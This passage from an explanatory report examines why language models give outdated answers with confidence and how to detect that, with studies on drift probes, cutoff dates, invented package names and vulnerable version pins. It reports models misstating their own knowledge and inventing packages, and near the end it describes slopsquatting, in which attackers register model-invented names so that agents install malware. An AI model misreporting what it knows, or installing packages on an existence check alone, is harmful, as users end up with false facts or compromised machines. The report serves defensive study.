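To act on the prediction, Sun and colleagues start the model's reply for it with a short sentence that announces either a direct answer or a tool call. The model continues from there. They call the method Probe&Prefill. Averaged over the six models, the changes from the default prompt were:

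| Method | Tool calls per task | Accuracy, all tasks (points) | Accuracy, hard tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: use tools only if necessary | −0.06 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Prompt: tools are expensive, use sparingly | −0.46 | −8.4 | −11.1 |
| The same, with reasoning about need first | −1.00 | −19.7 | −29.3 |
| Probe&Prefill | −0.48 | −1.7 | −0.8 |

Asking the model to call tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. Telling it that tools were expensive saved about as many calls as the classifier did but lost five times as much accuracy, because it also suppressed calls on the hard tasks. Requiring the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool worked badly with the Llama models. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 83% to 48% accuracy because it wrote that it would call a tool but then never produced a valid call.

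A common measure of such classifiers, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen task that needs the tool above one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Sun and colleagues' classifiers scored between 0.89 and 0.96. Wu and colleagues built similar classifiers for their six open models, and these scored lower on requests from real users, with 0.55 to 0.80 on the entity task and 0.54 to 0.67 on the user queries. When2Tool probably makes classification easier. Its easy knowledge tasks cover facts like the capital of France, and its hard ones cover fictional entities and invented events, so the tasks that need the tool are nearly the same as the unfamiliar ones. Neither group covers well-known facts that have recently changed.

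The classifier had a mixed effect on Wu and colleagues' scores. It raised GPT-OSS-120B from 0.72 to 0.76 on the entity task but lowered it from 0.57 to 0.50 on the user queries. Mistral rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on the entity task because it searched more often, not because it chose better when to search. With the classifier, it searched on 73% of requests, and searching on a random 73% would be expected to give about the same score (0.70 + 0.73 × 0.13 ≈ 0.79). A classifier of this kind also predicts only whether a search is needed. Wu and colleagues had much less success predicting whether a search would help, since that depends on what the search returns.

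Cheng and colleagues used their own classifier to force or block the token that opens a tool call. On held-out TruthfulQA questions, wrong decisions fell from 30% to 20% for Qwen3-8B and from 29% to 16% for Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that the classifier was right in most of the cases where the model had originally been wrong. They describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, and the title of Sun and colleagues' paper likewise says that agents know when to call tools. The evidence doesn't establish that the models know this, because a classifier can pick up signs that a task is difficult, and information that a researcher can read from a model's activations may have little influence on its output, as Che and Li showed for the Gemma features.

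Such a classifier has a more basic weakness when used for validation. Suppose a developer had trained one for the VAT agent before July 2025. The model gave the correct rate of 22% without a lookup, so the training labels marked these invoices as not needing one. When the rate rose to 24%, the model's weights stayed the same and only the invoice date changed in the prompt, so the classifier would probably have kept marking the invoices as not needing a lookup. The developer could instead label every question about a tax rate as needing a lookup, but the classifier would then detect only that the question is about a tax rate, which the developer of a validation step already knows.

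## Why outdated knowledge comes with confidence

The model that approved the August invoice stated the 22% rate as plainly as it would have stated a correct one. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour in a question about workplace safety. When asked indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention, Llama 3.1 70B answered from older, less protective US thresholds. The EU had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024, but the model gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

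### Two causes of a stale answer

One cause is drift, where the fact changes after the training data ends. The August invoice is an example, because a model with a cutoff in mid-2024 has no text in which 24% is Estonia's current rate. The other cause is what *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) calls parametric temporal conflict, where the model can produce the newer fact but gives the older one a higher probability. A model trained on text up to the end of 2025 has both rates in its training data and may still answer 22%. Old software version numbers can persist in the same way. A later cutoff removes the drift up to that date, but the model may still have the conflict.

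The two causes can also combine. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models who held various posts and owned various companies in particular years. When they asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before that model's training cutoff. The club changed coaches again after the cutoff.

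On facts that changed after the cutoff, the six models often named somebody whose term had ended before the cutoff. Together they gave 454 such answers, compared with 396 naming whoever held the post at the cutoff. Another 2,139 answers matched nobody in the records. Most of these were probably invented, though some may reflect gaps in the records.

### How repetition turns into confidence

Training adjusts a model so that it gives high probability to the words that actually follow in its training text. Suppose that a sentence such as "The registration fee is" continues with amount i in n_i places, and that nothing in the sentence indicates a date. The training penalty for this sentence is −Σ n_i log p_i, where p_i is the probability the model gives to amount i. The penalty is smallest when

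p_i = n_i / Σ n,

so the best the model can do is reproduce the proportions in the text. The age of each mention does not enter the formula.

An imaginary fee stood at €50 for ten years and then rose to €60. The table compares a model whose training data ends before the rise with one whose data ends a year after it. The last row covers a different fee that has never changed and that few people write about. All the counts are invented.

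| Case | Mentions in the training text | Likeliest answer | Probability | Entropy | Correct today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data ends before the rise | €50: 980; €55 (a misprint): 20 | €50 | 0.98 | 0.14 bits | No |
| Data ends a year after the rise | €50: 980; €60: 100; €55: 20 | €50 | 0.89 | 0.57 bits | No |
| Obscure fee, never changed | €35: 2; €30: 1; €40: 1 | €35 | 0.50 | 1.50 bits | Yes |

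Entropy, −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, is a standard measure of uncertainty. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. In the table, the two outdated answers have low entropy and the correct one has the highest. A developer who looked up only high-entropy answers would therefore check the fee that never changed and miss both outdated ones.

Low entropy means that the model's possible answers agree, in this example because the training texts agreed. When the fee rises, the numbers in the first row stay the same because the model's weights do not change. Asking repeatedly does not help either. If the software picks answers at random according to these probabilities, the model in the first row has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of answering €50 ten times out of ten. Elbadry and colleagues report that their models likewise retrieved the same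 outdated name across independent samples.

Real models learn from dates and context as well as from how often a fact appears, and later stages of training change which answers they favour. Hossain and colleagues suggest that older facts have an advantage because they appear more often in the training data, but they tested this only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families.

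### A probe for facts that have changed

A model's confidence is a poor indicator of how old its knowledge is, so Elbadry and colleagues looked for a separate signal inside the models. They took 1,342 facts about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and company owners from Wikidata, a public database that records when people took up and left a post. They used these facts to write 3,511 questions, each naming a year between 2010 and 2026. The six models had between two and nine billion weights and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

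For each model, the researchers marked a fact as drifted if the holder at the cutoff differed from the holder in their 2026 copy of Wikidata. They then trained a linear probe, the same kind of classifier Sun and colleagues used to predict whether a tool was needed. The probe takes the model's activations as it begins its answer and outputs a drift score. All questions about a given fact went into either the training set or the test set, so the probe could not rely on memorising which facts had changed.

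The probe distinguished questions with drift from those without it at an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing. Eleven methods that measure confidence, consistency or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. Flagging the most uncertain fifth of answers missed 55% of the answers naming somebody who had left before the cutoff. About 31% of those answers were more confident than the typical correct answer.

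The year in the question could have made the probe look better than it is. Most questions with drift concern years after the cutoff, so a probe could score well by learning that "2025" means drift and "2014" does not. The AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 comes only from questions about years after the cutoff. With all years included, it was higher, at 0.94 to 0.98. The year probably still helps the probe somewhat, since a post is more likely to have changed hands by 2026 than by 2024.

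Comparison with the formula p = 1 − e^(−λτ) helps show how much this could explain. Elbadry and colleagues estimated λ from how often each fact had changed before the cutoff, and set τ to the time between the cutoff and the year in the question. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula alone scored 0.71, higher than any confidence method, and the probe scored 0.91.

The researchers also simulated a developer who can afford to verify only 20% of the answers:

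| How the developer chooses what to verify | Stale facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Disagreement in meaning among repeated answers | 24% |
| Probe trained to predict whether the answer is correct | 29% |
| Entropy of the first word or word-piece of the answer | 45% |
| The formula, using the fact's past changes | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

First-token entropy did better here than the near-chance AUROC of confidence methods would suggest. This may be because the model has no firm answer for many drifted facts, and entropy detects those but misses the ones the model answers confidently. The formula did slightly better still without access to the model, so it is the practical choice for a developer who uses a commercial model and cannot read its activations. Even the probe missed 37% of the stale facts, which a validation step needs to catch.

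It is less clear what the probe detects. A model whose data ended in 2022 contains nothing about an appointment in 2024, so the probe must rely on signs that tend to accompany change, such as a post with high turnover or a holder whose term was nearing its end. Its weaker results are consistent with this explanation. The AUROC fell to 0.78 for facts that had never changed before the cutoff. It was also 0.78 for the quarter of facts that texts least often mention together with a date, compared with 0.95 for the quarter most often mentioned with one.

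Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal also depends on the model. They asked pairs of models the same questions in cases where the holder had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels from that model's cutoff, so part of the difference may come from the probes.

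The signal has little effect on what the user sees, which is an equally fluent name whether the answer is outdated or invented. Within the models, both kinds of answer build up through the layers in nearly the same pattern, although a second probe could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99.

### When the newer fact is present but loses

To show parametric temporal conflict, Hossain and colleagues had to rule out the simpler explanation that the model had never learned the newer fact. They collected 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which one office-holder directly succeeded another between 2010 and 2024. For each case they measured the probability of both names in four models that had not yet received training for chat. They scored each name by its average log-probability per token, so that long names did not lose merely for being long. The test had three steps:

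1. Ask an undated question, such as "Who is the head coach of" a given club, and score both names.
2. Ask the same question "as of" a date within the newer person's term, and score both names again.
3. Keep the case only if the newer name averages at least −3 in the dated question, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token.

A kept case counts as a conflict if the model chooses the older name when the question is undated and the newer name when it is dated. When the question was undated, the models chose the older name in 53% to 54% of all cases, little more than chance, so many of these choices probably reflect missing knowledge. Depending on the model, 28% to 66% of the cases passed the third step, and only a small share of those were conflicts.

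Hossain and colleagues then tried two simple changes to the wording of the undated question, putting a date in front of it or adding an instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact:

| Model | Conflicts | Share of kept cases | Newer name wins with a date | Newer name wins with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 101 | 4.1% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 248 | 7.1% | 78% | 28% |
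| Mistral 7B | 481 | 8.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 596 | 10.3% | 81% | 19% |

The date worked far better than the instruction. This makes sense if the model has learned which names go with which years but not which of them is current. The recovery rates somewhat overstate the date's effect, because a case counted as a conflict only if a similar date cue had already brought out the newer name. The researchers also chose the date knowing when the newer person held office, and they compared two names they supplied themselves. When the models wrote freely, the output often contained no name.

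A further experiment supports the view that the newer fact was available. The researchers copied the last token's activations at a single layer from the dated question into the undated one. At the best layer, this switched the answer to the newer name in 72% to 85% of the conflicts they tested.

Developers cannot easily list the facts at risk in advance. Of 1,287 cases that were conflicts in at least one of the four models, only six were conflicts in all four. Heads of state were the most affected group in every model, with rates between 7% and 24%.

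### Why one detector worked and the other did not

Hossain and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognise a conflict from the activations that the undated question produced. Its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.66, compared with 0.80 to 0.93 for the drift probe. At the main threshold they tested, it caught 3% to 23% of the conflicts.

Some of the reasons are statistical. Conflicts made up only 2% to 7% of the test cases, and the smallest model had 123 conflicts to train on. The scores for conflicts and other cases overlapped so heavily that no threshold separated them. The researchers also kept all cases about the same club, country or company in either the training set or the test set. An earlier version without this split gave AUROCs 0.03 to 0.13 higher, because the classifier had seen some of the test subjects in training.

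The larger reason is that the two classifiers had different tasks. The drift probe separates facts that have changed since the cutoff from facts that have not, so any sign that a post changes hands often is useful to it. All 8,746 cases in the conflict study are posts that changed hands, so a sign of turnover cannot show in which cases the model favours the older name. The conflict classifier has to predict how two names will compare under two different questions, using the activations for only one of those questions. The drift probe also reads the activations after the model has begun to answer, while the conflict classifier reads them at the end of the question.

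The drift probe's good results therefore do not carry over to conflicts. A developer who relied on it would have no tested way to detect a model that was trained after July 2025 but still answers 22%.

### When a model's knowledge really ends

Which of the two causes applies depends on when the model's knowledge ends, and the developer's published date is only approximate. Researchers can estimate the real date by asking about facts from successive months and finding where accuracy drops. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this with 9,000 multiple-choice questions on Chinese and US financial facts, and places the boundary at the first month in which accuracy has fallen to its later, low level.

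| Model | Developer's cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

The published cutoff dates seem fairly accurate. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol could be anywhere from March to June, so even that gap may be small. A model's knowledge can extend slightly past its published cutoff, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the release date as the firm upper limit for models whose weights do not change after release.

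A model's knowledge can decline gradually, which a single cutoff date doesn't show. The accuracy of Claude Haiku 5.5 began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its boundary. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic publishes two dates, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the end of the training data. Pęzik and colleagues tested models on 1,713 questions about news events and found two separate drops for Claude Sonnet 4. On a scale from 0 to 2, its average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Anthropic gives January 2025 as the cutoff, which matches only the later drop.

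The date when a model's knowledge ends also depends on the kind of fact. Llama 3.3 70B has a published cutoff of December 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues estimate that its knowledge of news ends around October 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on share prices, interest rates and other US financial figures, and its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. If a model's knowledge of some kind of fact ends two and a half years before its published cutoff, that knowledge is four years old eighteen months after the cutoff. For a fact that changes once in five years on average, the chance of a change is then 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%, instead of the 26% calculated from the published cutoff.

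A model's report of its own knowledge cutoff can be wrong, so the cutoff has to be measured. GPT-OSS-120B reported September 2021, its developer gives July 2024, and Pęzik and colleagues measured September 2023. They instructed each model to write "I don't know" when it did not have the answer. On questions about events after the last measured drop, where a model's knowledge ends, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%, but GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% and answered the rest. Questions about changed facts may be harder still to decline, because a question like "What is Estonia's standard VAT rate?" has the same wording before and after the rate changes.

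Models' statements about whether they know a particular fact are unreliable in both directions. Qian and colleagues had models pick a value together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". GPT-5 chose "I know" for 38% of the facts, but when asked for the value alone, it correctly answered 61% of those it had said it did not know. Qwen3-8B chose "I know" for 71% of the facts and was right on only 38% of those, compared with about 27% for guessing.

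### What year a model takes it to be

A model that takes its training period to be the present has no reason to treat 22% as an old rate. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. One was to ask the model what year it is. The other was to give it openings such as "In 2021 there" and compare the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". The first year in which the present and future forms outweigh the past ones is the current year implied by the model's use of tense.

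In 13 models without chat training, the implied year was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average. An older method, which measures how well a model predicts documents from different dates, was off by 2.7 years. After chat training, the stated year and the implied year both fell within a year of the cutoff. Unless it is given the date, a chat-trained model tends to write as if its training data had just ended.

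Counts of dates and tenses in the training text seem to shape both the year a model implies and the year it states. When training of the OLMo 2 models switched to a newer mix of text, their implied year moved later, and so did the year implied by simple counts of dates and tenses in that text. Shifting every year in the chat-training data by a fixed amount moved the stated year by the same amount.

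Many developers put the current date in the model's instructions. This changes what the model says about the date much more than how it writes. When the system prompt gave a target year between 1900 and 2250, an OLMo 2 model trained to use such prompts stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B did better, with 100% and 53%. Most of these years are far from the present, so the results are weak evidence about the shift of a year or two that a working agent needs. Verb tense is also only an indirect sign of which facts the model will recall.

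Whether the date improves a stale answer depends on why the answer is stale. Hossain and colleagues found that it often helps in a conflict. With drift, the date cannot supply the missing value. The August invoice, for example, already included the date when the model approved 22%. Similarly, when Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if on a past date, the share of answers that included a claim to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%.

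Supplying the date is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and a dated lookup needs it, though a long-running agent will need the date refreshed. The date might also lead the model to account for the age of its knowledge and call a tool. These experiments didn't test that possibility because none of them gave the model a tool to call.

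## Package names and versions, a case with public registries

To count a model's outdated and invented answers, researchers need a record of what was true on each date. Software packages are one of the few subjects with such a record that anyone can query for free. Coding agents also choose packages often, so these errors have practical consequences.

### Registries, pins and vulnerability databases

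A package is ready-made code that programmers install instead of writing their own. Developers publish packages on registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and other programmers install them by name (Li and Gao, 2025, *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*). The command "pip install requests" fetches the newest release of a Python package called requests. Adding a version number, as in "requests==2.31.0", pins the version, so the command fetches exactly that release. Pinning prevents a new release from unexpectedly changing how a program behaves, but it also keeps the old release in place after someone finds a security flaw in it.

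Vulnerability databases list security flaws, the versions they affect and the dates they became public. One of them, Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV), covers registries including PyPI and npm, and also lists known malicious packages.

The three questions about the Estonian invoice apply here too. A package name can be well formed even if no such package exists, and a version number can fit a project's numbering even if the project never released that version. A version that was a good choice in 2023 may have a known flaw today. A program can check all of this for thousands of answers. Because releases and known flaws are dated, it can also determine what was true when a model wrote its code or when its training data ended.

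### Names that no registry contains

A package hallucination occurs when a model recommends a package that does not exist. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) provided the first large measurement, based on 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code generated with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist.

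Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, reports these rates:

| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Responses with an invented name | Refusals and empty responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
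| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate by mentions and the lowest by responses because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and responses without code contain no package names. The models, which have since been superseded, answered directly instead of working as agents with tools, so the rates describe what models produce from memory.

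Open models have improved a great deal since 2024, judging by DeepSeek V3.2, but commercial models show little sign of improvement. The best commercial model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, nearly the same as the best one here. The new figures also include corrections that the 2024 figures lack. With the earlier method, the same 2026 responses give rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, a range that includes the 2024 commercial average.

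How often models invent package names depends heavily on the prompt. Across Churilov's five models, invented names made up 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions in answers to real programmers' questions, and 4.8% to 5.4% in answers to questions that a language model had written from package descriptions. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found almost no invented names from six models on 189 ordinary tasks involving well-known libraries. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) put fabricated package names into the prompts of eight small open models, and the share of invented names rose by up to 45 percentage points. An agent will therefore rarely invent a package when it writes routine code, but may do so often when the request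 is unusual or misleading.

### How 127 shared names became 104

All five of Churilov's models invented some of the same names. Earlier versions of the paper put the number at 127, and the fourth version puts it at 104. The earlier versions compared each name with fixed lists of packages from 2025, which lacked anything registered later. The fourth version reads the live registries in four steps:

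1. Query two sources for each name. For PyPI these are two separate interfaces of the registry, and for npm they are the registry and deps.dev, a separate package database.
2. Count "found" as existing, "not found" as absent, and anything else, such as a timeout, as unknown.
3. Repeat the queries at least 12 hours later. Accept a name as absent only if both sources returned "not found" both times, and mark it as unknown if they disagree.
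4. If the package exists, compare its creation date with the time when the model wrote the name. If the package is older, the model was right. If it is newer, the model invented the name and somebody registered it afterwards.

The fourth step serves the same purpose as the time of supply on a VAT invoice. Without the creation date, the registry's state in November 2026 is not enough to determine whether a package name existed in April.

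Most of the change in the count had a different cause. In Python, the name that appears in code can differ from the name that a programmer installs. Programmers install scikit-learn, for example, but write "import sklearn". The earlier versions treated such import names as package names, and if the lists did not contain one, they counted it as invented even though the code was correct. The fourth version recognises about 1,157 common import names. The full reckoning is:

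| Step | Names |
|---|---|
| Reported in earlier versions | 127 |
| Recount of the stored data, which did not reproduce the 127 | 139 |
| Import names of real packages | −26 |
| Packages that already existed | −5 |
| Error in extracting a name from a response | −1 |
| Status unknown | −3 |
| Invented by all five models | 104 |

Import names also accounted for the largest correction to the rates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Churilov removed 296 of 1,394 supposedly invented mentions, including 189 import names. The corrected rates probably still count some rarer import names as invented. Djire and colleagues describe a related error in earlier evaluations, which counted modules that come with the programming language as invented because no registry lists them. This error inflated Python rates by up to 9.4 percentage points in their tests, though Churilov found no such names among the candidates.

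An agent can make the same mistakes. A "not found" result is informative only if the agent looked up the package's install name in the registry for the right language. If it looks up an import name instead, it may reject correct code or find an unrelated package with that name.

The 104 shared names also show the limits of asking a second model for confirmation. Churilov suggests that tutorials and documentation often refer to packages by informal or module names, and that model developers all train on similar text. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a system that passed a task to Llama 3.3 70B whenever Llama 3.1 8B kept recommending suspicious packages. The larger model also failed on 71 of the 85 tasks it received.

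### Real packages with old versions

A model can name a real package and still pin a bad version. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with PinTrace, a set of 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow that involve 267 Python packages. They asked ten models to answer each question with code and to write a version number beside every imported package, then checked the versions against PyPI and OSV data from February 2026.

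Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions had a flaw with a severity rating of high or critical. Several features of the study affect how to read these figures:

- The percentages are shares of all 1,000 tasks, including those where the model left out some versions. Wang and colleagues filled each gap with the newest release as of February 2026. The lowest figure, 36.7%, belongs to Qwen3-30B, which gave versions for only 27% of its packages. The five models that gave versions for at least 88% were between 46% and 52%.
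- The newest release can be vulnerable too. The most common vulnerable version in the study, with 400 uses across all ten models, was Django 6.0.1. That release dates from January 2026, after the published cutoff of every model that has one, so most of these uses probably come from the filled gaps and not from the models.
- Every package in the test had at least one vulnerability on record, so a random sample of code would probably give lower rates. A vulnerable version is also not always exploitable in a particular program.

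Wang and colleagues ran a second version of the test that gives a rough idea of how much the models' own choices contribute. When they asked for a separate file listing the required packages, GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6% of them, compared with 95% before, and the share of tasks with a known vulnerability fell from 46% to 28%. If the model leaves out the version, the installation software looks up the newest release in the registry at the time of installation, though that release is not necessarily safe.

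About 11% of the version numbers that models wrote beside imports matched no release on PyPI. For example, several models left off the last part of OpenCV's four-part version numbers. Most of the unmatched numbers followed the package's numbering style.

Agents that work on real projects choose vulnerable versions much less often. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 2,807 popular projects. Of the package versions that agents added or updated, 2.46% had a vulnerability that was already public, compared with 1.64% for humans. A patched version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The 2.46% rate is per package rather than per task, which alone makes it lower than the PinTrace figures. The agents and humans may have had different tasks, and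 the data do not show whether the agents looked anything up.

In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) found that agents added new packages in only 1.3% of pull requests but specified a version in 75% of those cases.

### Why a later cutoff does not bring newer versions

If the training cutoff were the only problem, models would choose versions whose flaws became public after it. Wang and colleagues found the opposite. Between 72% and 91% of the vulnerabilities in each model's chosen versions were public before that model's cutoff. The versions were also old by the models' own standards, with a median release date 9 to 31 months before the cutoff. The paper gives enough detail to compare five models:

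| Model | Training cutoff | Median release date of chosen versions | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | April 2024 | July 2023 | 9 |
| Qwen3-235B | December 2024 | March 2023 | 21 |
| Qwen3-30B | December 2024 | May 2023 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | About April 2024 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | January 2026 | June 2023 | 31 |

Qwen3.5's training cutoff is 21 months later than Kimi K2.5's, but the package version it typically chooses is a month older.

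The likely reason is that old versions appear far more often in the training text, just as ten years of mentions outweighed one in the registration fee example. Pins make this imbalance worse. A project that pins a release keeps that line until somebody changes it, and public copies of the project repeat it. A warning about the release appears in far fewer places, and seldom next to the pin. The models' choices fit this pattern. For requests, which has more than 50 releases, 75% of the versions that models wrote were 2.31.0, and for numpy, 43% were 1.24.3. Models from different developers tended to write the same releases, which suggests that the cause is in the training text they share.

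Wang and colleagues did not examine any training data, so this explanation is an inference. The gaps are also uncertain. Six of the ten cutoffs, including those behind the 9-month and 31-month figures, come from the models' own answers, which are often wrong. Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, so a cutoff one month earlier is hard to believe. GPT-5.4's 16-month gap is more reliable because its cutoff is published. Three quarters of the questions also date from 2020 to 2022, which may lead the models to give older versions.

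### Safety instructions and supplied versions

Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. One was an instruction to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. The other was to look up a suitable version of each package beforehand and put it in the prompt. They chose the newest release without a known vulnerability, which existed for 91% of the packages, and otherwise the one with the fewest. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one known vulnerability:

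| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety instruction | Supplied versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.4% | 49.4% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 50.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.7% | 36.8% | 23.0% |
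| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.1% | 50.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.7% | 49.9% | 27.6% |

The instruction helped by 2.2 percentage points at most, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with it. To follow it, a model has to link specific version numbers to specific warnings, and the prompt doesn't provide those links. Supplying the versions cut the share by more than half for eight of the ten models. Some vulnerabilities remained because a few packages had no clean release and the models added packages not on the supplied list.

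The experiment used the same OSV data to choose the supplied versions and to grade the results. It therefore shows that models mostly use the versions they receive, but not that those versions would stay safe, since a list from February would miss a flaw that became public in March.

Supplied versions also made the code more likely to run, because many of the old releases would not install on a recent version of Python. On a separate set of 724 tasks with automatic tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7% with its own versions and 46% with supplied ones. GPT-5.4, whose own versions mostly installed, went from 49% to 47%. Adding extracts from the packages' documentation to the prompt changed little.

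### When an attacker can write to the record

An agent could avoid most invented package names by checking that each package exists before installing it, but this check fails if an attacker has already registered the name. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and as Churilov notes, neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can therefore prompt popular models for code, collect the package names that do not exist, and register malicious packages under them. Hillah and colleagues trace the term "slopsquatting" for this attack to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation in April 2025.

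The attack defeats an existence check. Once the attacker registers the name, the registry returns "found" instead of "not found", and the agent installs the package instead of stopping. Spracklen and colleagues made this point in their 2024 study and also warned that installing a package can let its author run any code on the machine. An agent therefore cannot safely try out a package by installing it outside an isolated environment.

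An existence check would pass the changed-record test, since its result depends on the registry. The check is still weak because an attacker can add an entry to PyPI, whereas a supplier who sends a false VAT invoice cannot change the Estonian rate table to match. A PyPI entry shows only that somebody published something under that name.

Churilov measured how often people register package names that models have invented. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) were registered within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, which npm later removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some. The list of names that all five models invented was accidentally public during this time. Those names were registered no more often than the rest, but the sample was too small to detect an increase of less than about tenfold.

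The models suggested at least 23 packages that had hosted malware before the study began. The registries had removed the malware, but npm had left harmless placeholders under 13 of the names, so an existence check for those names still returns "found".

Other details in the registry can help identify a suspicious package. Hillah and colleagues flag packages that are less than about six months old and have a single release, no named author or almost no description. In a test with requests for obscure or invented libraries, these rules flagged ten code samples that had passed an existence check. The samples involved two real packages. Neither had a malware report, and the researchers stress that both may be legitimate. The 30% probability they assign to a recent package without a named author is their judgement, not a measurement.

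Raj and Sahu combined an existence check with a classifier that relies mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to a GitHub page. Half of their 179 warnings were about packages that already existed. An existence check alone would have passed these packages. However, the study did not establish that they were harmful, and a single name accounted for 36 of the warnings.

Training a model on registry data has the same weakness. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) reduced invented names by 88% by retraining models to favour names that exist and avoid names that do not. But if an attacker has already registered an invented name, this training treats it as valid and makes the model more likely to suggest it.

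### The record each check needs

Whether an agent should install a package is really several questions, and they need different records:

| Question | Record to read | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the package exist? | The registry's entry for the exact install name | An attacker may have registered the name |
| Is it the package this code needs? | The project's official documentation, or a maintained table of import and install names | Such tables cover only common packages |
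| Has anyone reported it as malware? | Malicious-package reports, such as those in OSV | Nobody may have noticed the malware yet |
| Does it look newly planted? | Creation date, release history and author details in the registry | Honest new projects can look the same, and an attacker can fill in the details |
| Does this version exist? | The package's release history, including withdrawn releases | A genuine release may be vulnerable |
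| Does this version have a known flaw? | A vulnerability database | A flaw may not be public yet |
| May this project use it? | The organisation's list of approved packages | The list may be out of date |

The list of approved packages offers the best protection against slopsquatting, because an outsider cannot add a name to it. It suits an organisation that uses the same few hundred packages repeatedly, and it stops the agent from installing a new package until a person has reviewed it. However, a release that had no known flaws when somebody approved it may have a published one by the time the agent installs it, so the agent still has to query the vulnerability database on the day it installs the package.

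## When the model has the record and still gets it wrong

A lookup puts the record's value into the model's input, but the model still has to write the answer. For the August invoice, where the correct rate is 24%, this can go wrong in four ways:

- The lookup returns 24%, and the model approves 22% anyway because it learned that rate in training.
- The lookup returns every rate since 2023 with its dates, and the model reads the row for early 2025.
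- The lookup returns 24%, and the model reports it correctly but adds that the rate will lapse at the end of 2028, which the table does not contain.
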